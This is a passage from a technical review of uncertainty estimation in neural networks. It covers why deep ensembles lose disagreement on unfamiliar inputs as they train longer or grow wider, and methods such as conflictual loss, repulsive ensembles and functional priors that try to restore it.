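Young then tested whether ensembles measure this permanent uncertainty on the noisy problem, where its true value is 0.368. Each ensemble had eight networks with 32 hidden units each, and Young repeated the experiment ten times. The average mutual information among the eight networks was 0.231 after 10 training steps and fell steadily to 0.00035 after 30,000. The early value came from the random initial weights, so it didn't measure the permanent uncertainty either.

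The networks came to agree because training moved them all towards a 50/50 prediction, which has the lowest expected loss given only coin flips from input 0. In an ensemble that represented the posterior correctly, about half of the networks would give a probability of 90% and the other half 10%. Young proves that disagreement vanishes whenever enough training leads every network to the same best prediction, regardless of its random initialization.

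This result doesn't transfer directly to ordinary OOD detection, because the networks trained on new tasks at every step instead of one fixed dataset. Each step used 256 tasks, each with its own hidden bit, 12 labels from input 0, and one label from input 1 as the answer. By the end, the networks had trained on about 7.7 million answers from the supposedly unfamiliar input, which is how they learned to predict 50/50 there. By contrast, a classifier trained on cats and ships gets no labels for house numbers. The experiment is a better guide to systems that train on large numbers of simulated tasks, such as prior-fitted networks for tabular data. Even for those systems, a detector could use the entropy of the averaged prediction, which stays near its maximum of 0.693 when every network predicts 50/50.

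Young's second result is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble. It concerns linear models with more weights than training examples, trained until they fit noise-free labels exactly. If the initial weights are independent with variance $\alpha^2$, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2,$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of $x$ that lies outside every direction in the training inputs. Training determines the model completely within those directions and leaves the initial weights untouched outside them. The disagreement is therefore leftover initialisation noise, and longer training does not remove it. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples. The median error was 1.9% for initial standard deviations from about 0.03 to 10.

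With a Gaussian prior of variance $\tau^2$, the exact posterior variance is $\tau^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$. The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which depends only on how the user chose to initialise the models. Young presents this as evidence that ensemble disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty.

This criticism matters less for OOD detection, because the factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ is the same for every input and so changes neither the ranking of inputs nor the separation index. In a nonlinear network, however, a different initial scale can change which features the network learns, so it might change the ranking. The wrong scale matters more when a user interprets the spread as the likely size of an error.

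### Random starts and random data

If ensemble disagreement comes mostly from the training process, training length could change it a great deal even with the same data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* measures how much of the disagreement comes from training randomness and how much from the data. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made 25 versions of the training set by giving every example a random weight, then trained 25 networks with different random seeds on each version. Disagreement among networks trained on the same version measures the effect of training randomness, and disagreement between the average predictions for different versions measures the effect of which data happened to be available.

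The data effect was 11% as large as the training effect on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet and 37% on a collection of news articles. The ratio was highest, at 66%, on a set of 900 images of skin lesions. That experiment trained only a small network on features from a fixed pretrained one, which may have reduced the randomness from training.

The paper presents these results as support for deep ensembles because the ensembles captured most of the estimated mutual information, and it proves that this estimate is close to the exact value on large datasets. The proof assumes that the data identify a single best set of weights and that training finds it. Under those assumptions, the random seed would make no difference, so the proof doesn't explain why the seed had the larger effect in the experiments. Young's examples break the first assumption, because their training data cannot identify the unknown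 quantity. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

All the measurements used fully trained networks and ordinary test inputs. They show that training randomness matters, but not how its effect changes with training time or differs on OOD inputs.

### Evidence from detectors that are not Bayesian

Several studies have tracked OOD detection in single networks or generative models during training, and most found that it eventually gets worse. These studies are indirect evidence about Bayesian networks, because none measures disagreement between sampled predictions.

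Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used the energy score to detect three OOD datasets. Detection was good around epoch 60, when the training loss was already small. After that, the network became more confident on OOD images as well as familiar ones, and the two sets of scores overlapped more. The loss on test images was still falling, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. They also found a checkpoint that detected OOD images better than the final network when they used other architectures, learning rate schedules and training sets.

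The best checkpoint would usually outperform the last one even if detection only fluctuated at random, so the growing overlap after epoch 60 is stronger evidence of a real decline. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to unusual training images, which the network learns last. The images it still misclassified at epoch 60 looked less typical of their classes. Memorising them may require features that also make the network confident about unfamiliar images.

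Picking the best checkpoint directly would require OOD examples, which a user usually doesn't have. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by switching off a random selection of the trained network's weights and measuring the training loss, which rises as a result. They then fine-tune the full network until its loss matches that higher value, so that it forgets some of the unusual images. This improved detection on standard benchmarks without any OOD data.

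Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, trained separate CIFAR-10 networks for seven lengths between 50 and 500 epochs. The learning rate fell to near zero by the end of every run, so the shorter runs were complete, not snapshots of longer ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving with longer training, but detection of house numbers seemed to get worse beyond 200 epochs. This decline is uncertain because they trained only three networks for each length, and the networks' AUROC varied much more than their accuracy.

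The same paper offers a rough way to separate the effect of data from the effect of training steps. In its main experiments, a 34-layer network trained either on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs or on 5,000 of them for 1,000 epochs. That is about 78,000 steps against 40,000, so the amount of data differed by a factor of ten but the number of steps only by a factor of two. With maximum probability as the score, the AUROC was:

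| OOD images | 5,000 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.605 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.778 | 0.867 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.754 | 0.743 |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 0.747 | 0.900 |
| Scenes | 0.812 | 0.932 |

Doubling the number of steps is unlikely to explain such large gains on four of the five sets, so the additional data itself probably helped. But the network with less data was trained on each image five times as often. If repeated exposure to the same images harms detection, as Zhu and colleagues' explanation implies, part of the difference could come from overtraining on the smaller set.

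Language models show a similar decline. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, fine-tuned three pretrained models to classify film reviews, news posts and questions, and saved checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 steps. The classifiers had converged after 3,000 steps and showed no overfitting by 20,000, but longer training made detection worse for almost every combination of model and score. The exception was RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the training average. The share of errors at a fixed threshold changed more than the AUROC did, so a user who checked only the AUROC would underestimate the damage. Colombo and colleagues recommend stopping early. Since these models started from pretrained weights, the result may not hold for networks trained from scratch.

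### When longer training helps

Generative models give a more mixed picture. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, trained Glow, a model that assigns a probability density to every image, on one dataset at a time. Their score measures how strongly a new image would change the model's parameters in a single training step. They compared partly trained models with models trained for 250 epochs:

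| Training images | OOD images | Partly trained (epochs) | 250 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.977 (10) | 0.924 |
| House numbers | Small ImageNet photographs | 0.983 (10) | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.541 (100) | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet photographs | 0.589 (100) | 0.700 |
| Small ImageNet photographs | House numbers | 0.895 (40) | 0.999 |

Montazeran and Köthe conclude that partly trained models mostly do as well as fully trained ones or better, but the last two rows of the table show large gains from longer training. They suggest that the complexity of the training images matters. When the model trained on simple pictures of house numbers, the scores of familiar and OOD images increasingly overlapped. When it trained on varied ImageNet photographs, the scores moved further apart. The epoch chosen for the partly trained model also differs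 between training sets, so some of its apparent advantage may come from choosing a favourable checkpoint.

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ImageNet classifiers and found that detection improved with accuracy up to the standard network, then declined slightly. This looks like the same rise and fall, but it is weaker evidence about training length because the networks differ in training method as well as number of epochs. Most of the networks in the rising part had trained on adversarial images, which lowers accuracy on ordinary ones, and were not early checkpoints of the standard network.

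### What growing confidence does to disagreement

The classifier studies suggest that a single network often becomes more confident on OOD images as training continues. In an ensemble, greater confidence can raise or lower mutual information. Suppose two networks give an OOD image probabilities of 60% and 40% for "cat", with "dog" as the only other class. Their mutual information is 0.02. If longer training pushes them to 99% and 1%, it rises to 0.64, and the detector works better. But if they start at 60% and 70% and both move to 99%, their mutual information falls from 0.006 to zero.

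Longer training can therefore make a single-network detector worse but improve an ensemble on the same images if the ensemble's networks favour different classes. If they favour the same class, longer training makes both detectors worse.

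## Why can large networks agree on unfamiliar inputs, and can disagreement be restored?

A larger network can fit the same training data in more ways, so samples from its posterior should disagree more. Fellaji and colleagues show that this holds for Bayesian linear regression. With $K$ uncorrelated features of typical size 1, $N$ training examples, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a prior variance of $\sigma_0^2$ for each weight, the average epistemic variance is about

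$$\frac{K}{1/\sigma_0^2 + N/\sigma^2},$$

which grows in proportion to $K$. Part of this growth comes from the prior, because every extra weight adds its own prior variance to the prediction. But even if the prior variance per weight shrinks as $1/K$, the epistemic variance still rises with $K$, only more slowly.

Average mutual information often rises when a neural network is made smaller, although it should fall. Fellaji and colleagues trained fully connected networks whose two hidden layers ranged from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024. For deep ensembles, moving to the next smaller network lowered the average mutual information on test images in none of the comparisons on MNIST, 17% of those on house numbers and 15% of those on CIFAR-10.

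### Large networks as hidden ensembles

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller networks inside it. If each wide network averages $M$ independent sub-networks whose predictions have variance $v$, the variance between the wide networks' predictions is $v/M$. With $M = 100$, the standard deviation between wide networks is a tenth of that between their sub-networks.

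Suppose two of four networks are certain an image shows a cat and the other two are certain it shows a dog. Their mutual information is 0.693. If we pair each cat network with a dog network and average the predictions within each pair, both pairs predict 50/50, so the mutual information between pairs is zero. All the disagreement is now within the pairs, so a detector that uses only the pair averages cannot measure it.

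Sub-networks that share layers and train together are unlikely to be independent. If the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right),$$

which never falls below $\rho v$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $M = 100$, the spread falls only threefold.

Kirsch first tested the idea on explicit ensembles of ensembles. In a one-dimensional regression problem with four training points, ten groups of networks agreed more and more as the group size rose from 1 to 64. Groups of decision trees did the same, so the effect comes from averaging, not from anything specific to neural networks.

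Kirsch then divided 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups and used the disagreement between groups to detect house numbers. Detection got slightly worse as the groups grew, and Kirsch attributes this to the loss of disagreement. However, the AUROC would not change if disagreement fell uniformly across inputs. The number of groups also fell from 24 to 2, which made the estimates of disagreement noisier, and this noise could explain some or all of the decline in detection.

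### Wider networks can agree more and still detect better

To test single networks of different widths, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on MNIST, with pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs:

| Hidden units | Test accuracy | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 32 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 5.7 | 0.824 |
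| 512 and 256 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 8.9 | 0.842 |
| 2,048 and 1,024 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 10.0 | 0.847 |
| 8,192 and 4,096 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 11.5 | 0.848 |

Disagreement fell by about three-quarters on digits but only by half on clothing. The ratio of disagreement on clothing to disagreement on digits therefore doubled, and detection improved slightly. The wide CIFAR-10 networks that Fellaji and Pennerath trained on few images may instead have lost proportionally more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

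These figures also count against the simplest version of Kirsch's account. If the number of independent sub-networks grew in proportion to width, networks 128 times as wide should have about 1/128 of the variance. Mutual information is roughly proportional to variance when disagreement is small, so it should have fallen by a similar factor. On digits, it fell only fourfold and had almost levelled off by the third row. The sub-networks would have to be strongly correlated to produce this pattern. Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations are possible.

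Kirsch also draws tentatively on the theory of infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent, which is said to imply that they all reach the same function whatever their initial weights. This holds only if they start from the same function. With the usual random initialisation, each network starts as a different random function, and training corrects it on the training inputs but leaves some of the randomness on other inputs. This matches Young's result for linear models with more weights than examples. Infinite width alone therefore does not remove disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

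### Extracting smaller networks from a large one

If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch learned ten masks for one MNIST network with hidden layers of 4,096 and 2,048 units. Each mask keeps some rows and columns of every weight matrix and drops the rest. The training objective rewarded masks that classified the training digits well and differed from one another.

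The ten extracted networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width, and their OOD detection came close to that of an ensemble of narrower networks. But extraction did not improve the detector. When the score was the entropy of the prediction, the extracted ensemble detected clothing less well than the single network it came from. It is also unclear whether the disagreement existed before extraction, because the objective explicitly rewarded differences between masks.

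For large image classifiers, Kirsch used a method that needs no training. These networks normally average their features over all parts of an image before classifying it. Removing that step gives a separate prediction for each part, and the disagreement between parts serves as the uncertainty score. Kirsch measured how strongly the score was related to accuracy on new ImageNet photographs, compared with the entropy of the original network:

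| Network | Original network, entropy | Largest extracted ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.046 | 0.054 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| MaxViT, a vision transformer | 0.043 | 0.037 |

The values are covariances, and higher is better. Two networks improved and two got worse, although weighting the parts of the image differently brought MaxViT back to 0.043. None of these tests used OOD images. Parts of an image can also disagree because they show different things, such as a cat in one corner and a sofa in another, so their disagreement is weak evidence about whether the network's weights are right.

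### Different weights, same function

The expectation that larger networks disagree more assumes that extra weights allow different predictions. Often they don't. Take a hidden ReLU unit that computes $\max(0, x)$ and has an output weight of 1. Two units can replace it, one with input and output weights of $\sqrt{c}$ and the other with input and output weights of $\sqrt{1-c}$. Together they compute

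$$c\max(0,x) + (1-c)\max(0,x) = \max(0,x)$$

for any $c$ between 0 and 1. The sum of the squared weights is always 2, so a Gaussian prior does not favour any value of $c$ either.

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyzes ReLU networks with one hidden layer and more units than the true function needs. With unlimited data, the posterior narrows to a single function, but many sets of weights that produce it remain possible. For a network with five inputs and two units that split the work of one, $c$ keeps a standard deviation of 0.19 regardless of the number of training examples. Rügamer checked the theory by sampling networks with up to 40 hidden units, trained on up to 16,384 examples from a five-unit network. The shares of work among the redundant units closely followed the predicted distribution.

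Counting weights therefore overstates how many different predictions a network can make. Redundancy explains why disagreement need not grow with network size, but it doesn't explain why disagreement shrinks. The result also depends on training inputs covering the whole input space, so that every hidden unit responds to some of them, and real images cover very little of that space. A unit that is inactive on every training image but active on an unfamiliar one can still produce disagreement, as can the weights on pixels that are black in every training image.

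### Graph networks that agree too much

Networks can also agree because their architecture favours one kind of solution. A graph neural network makes predictions for the nodes of a graph, such as the sensors on a road map, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring nodes. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) compared five-network ensembles with single networks on eight datasets. In classification, the ensembles assigned less than 1% more likelihood to the correct labels than a single network did, compared with about 20% more in well-known image benchmarks. In regression, the gain was typically about 5%.

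The networks had different weights but computed almost the same function. Averaging their weights usually gave a network that performed worse than a typical member, which would be unlikely if the weights were nearly the same.

Vieira and colleagues explain the agreement by the way these networks smooth their predictions across the graph. All members fit the labelled nodes, so they agree there. If each member's prediction can change by at most 0.1 from one node to the next, two members can differ by at most 0.6 three steps from a labelled node. Their theorem makes a similar argument using the total squared difference between neighbouring predictions. When the members fit the labels exactly, their total epistemic variance is at most

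$$\frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}.$$

Here $\rho$ limits the average total squared difference, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the smallest total consistent with the labels, and $\lambda_U$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the labelled ones. Strong smoothing brings $\rho$ close to $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$, which leaves little room for disagreement.

This agreement was not always justified. In a test on road traffic speeds, the ensemble's loss was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 from predicting the same average and spread for every sensor. A Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rose with distance from the labelled sensors, had a loss of 0.98. A variational graph network's loss was 1.32, so smoothing does not rule out useful uncertainty. When the type of node changed, predictions became much less accurate, but the ensembles' gain in likelihood stayed below 3%. Vieira and colleagues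 did not measure OOD detection itself.

### When less disagreement reflects less error

Less disagreement among larger models can be appropriate, because they also make smaller errors. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split a typical ensemble member's avoidable error into a part that averaging removes, which measures disagreement, and a part that remains because the members share it. In one family of models, their fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 31% and shared error by 42%. Disagreement therefore makes up a growing share of the avoidable error, although the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable error.

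Disagreement was also higher on specialised text, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary web text. It still shrank with model size on the specialised text, but the difference suggests that large language models keep some disagreement on unusual inputs.

Sharing part of the training reduces disagreement more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that networks that train as one for the first half of training and then separately lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent networks would have. If they separate with a tenth of training left, they lose about 82%. This supports the suspicion that the shared pretrained weights in the *probly* benchmark made its ensemble members too similar.

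A simple remedy is to add a penalty for agreement to the training loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this increased disagreement at every model size but made the individual models worse, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble. Any method that adds disagreement can have this problem, so higher disagreement alone does not show that the method works.

### Conflictual loss

Fellaji and colleagues make the networks disagree by giving each one a slight preference for a different class. For ten classes, the procedure is:

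1. Create ten networks and assign each a favourite class $c$.
2. Train each network separately with the loss

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \left[\log p(y \mid x, w) + \lambda \log p(c \mid x, w)\right].$$

3. Use mutual information among the ten trained networks as the uncertainty score.

The second term has the same effect as adding fake examples, which are training images labelled $c$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, there is one fake example for every 20 real ones. When there is little real evidence, the preferences should pull the networks towards different classes.

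The table compares this method with an ordinary deep ensemble. The figures are averages over many network widths and training sizes, including very small ones, so the accuracies are low.

| Training images | OOD images | Mutual information on familiar images, ordinary / conflictual | AUROC, ordinary / conflictual | Accuracy, ordinary / conflictual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.014 / 0.245 | 0.883 / 0.862 | 93.5% / 93.9% |
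| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.079 / 0.427 | 0.772 / 0.782 | 69.0% / 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.102 / 0.507 | 0.691 / 0.742 | 61.6% / 61.8% |

As expected, the conflictual ensemble almost always became more uncertain as the networks grew, and its accuracy did not drop. But detection clearly improved only on CIFAR-10. It got slightly worse on MNIST, where disagreement on familiar digits had risen 17-fold.

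Much of this disagreement comes from the method's design rather than from limited data. A network that minimises its loss perfectly on a familiar image gives about 95% to the correct class and 5% to its favourite class, unless the two are the same. Across ten such networks, mutual information is about 0.10. More data cannot remove this disagreement, because the number of fake examples grows with the number of real ones, whereas a genuine prior would lose influence as data accumulated. The fake labels apply only to training images, so the method relies on each network's bias towards its favourite class being stronger on unfamiliar images.

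For ten classes, the method takes about as much computation as an ordinary ensemble of ten networks. But it needs at least one network per class, so ImageNet would require at least 1,000 networks.

### Ensembles that repel one another

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a force that pushes ensemble members apart during training. Each update to member $i$ follows the direction

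$$\nabla \log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)},$$

where the kernel $k$ is large when two members are similar. The first term moves the member towards more probable weights, and the second moves it away from nearby members. Without the second term, every member could end up at the same peak of the posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that with infinitely many members, the repulsion spreads them out according to the exact posterior. In that limit, the method recovers the uncertainty that Bayes' rule prescribes and does not add any of its own.

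Real ensembles are small, and because different weights can compute the same function, repulsion can push two members far apart in weight space without changing what they predict. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also applied repulsion to the members' outputs on a batch of training images. On a one-dimensional problem, repelling outputs gave high uncertainty in the gap between two clusters of data, close to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result, while ordinary ensembles and repulsion between weights did not.

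The gains were smaller on images. The table gives results for the simplest version of each kind of repulsion:

| Training and OOD images | Measure | Ordinary ensemble | Repelling weights | Repelling outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, digits | AUROC, disagreement | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| | AUROC, entropy | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| | Accuracy | 91.1% | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | AUROC, disagreement | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.758 |
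| | AUROC, entropy | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.791 |
| | Accuracy | 85.6% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Repelling outputs slightly improved disagreement as a detection score on both datasets. But on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy and made entropy a worse score, and the ordinary ensemble's entropy remained the best detector. One likely reason is that the repulsion acts on training images, where the members ought to agree, and affects unfamiliar images only indirectly. The members must also train together, since each member's update depends on the other members.

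*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reduces computation by having the members share all their layers except the last. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the method applies the repulsion to unlabelled OOD images or to training images altered so heavily that their labels no longer apply. This targets the right kind of input and reportedly improves OOD detection with little extra computation. But the members are trained to disagree on those images, so they may not disagree on OOD inputs that don't resemble them.

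### Priors on functions

The remaining approach is to choose a prior that keeps predictions varied away from the data. This is hard to do by setting the variance of each weight, because it is difficult to tell which functions the resulting networks will compute. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) instead starts with a Gaussian process that describes the functions the user considers plausible. It then adjusts the weight prior to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the network's functions and those of the Gaussian process, which is roughly how far one distribution has to move to match the other. A Markov chain method, from the family that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, then samples the posterior. The paper reports large improvements in performance over other priors and over leading approximate methods.

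Of these remedies, a functional prior can best be justified as representing real ignorance, because the user states a belief before training and Bayes' rule then determines how much disagreement remains. The result is still only as good as that belief. In D'Angelo and Henning's tests on images, a prior based on pixel distance did not reliably outperform an ordinary ReLU prior. A prior that keeps more functions possible can also make predictions less accurate.

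The method also adds a matching stage before training, and Markov chain sampling already requires heavy computation. Later methods reduce this computation by approximating the network as linear around a Gaussian distribution over its weights, which allows variational inference directly on functions. D'Angelo and Fortuin's repulsion between outputs can also use a Gaussian process prior, so an ensemble could combine the two remedies without running a Markov chain.
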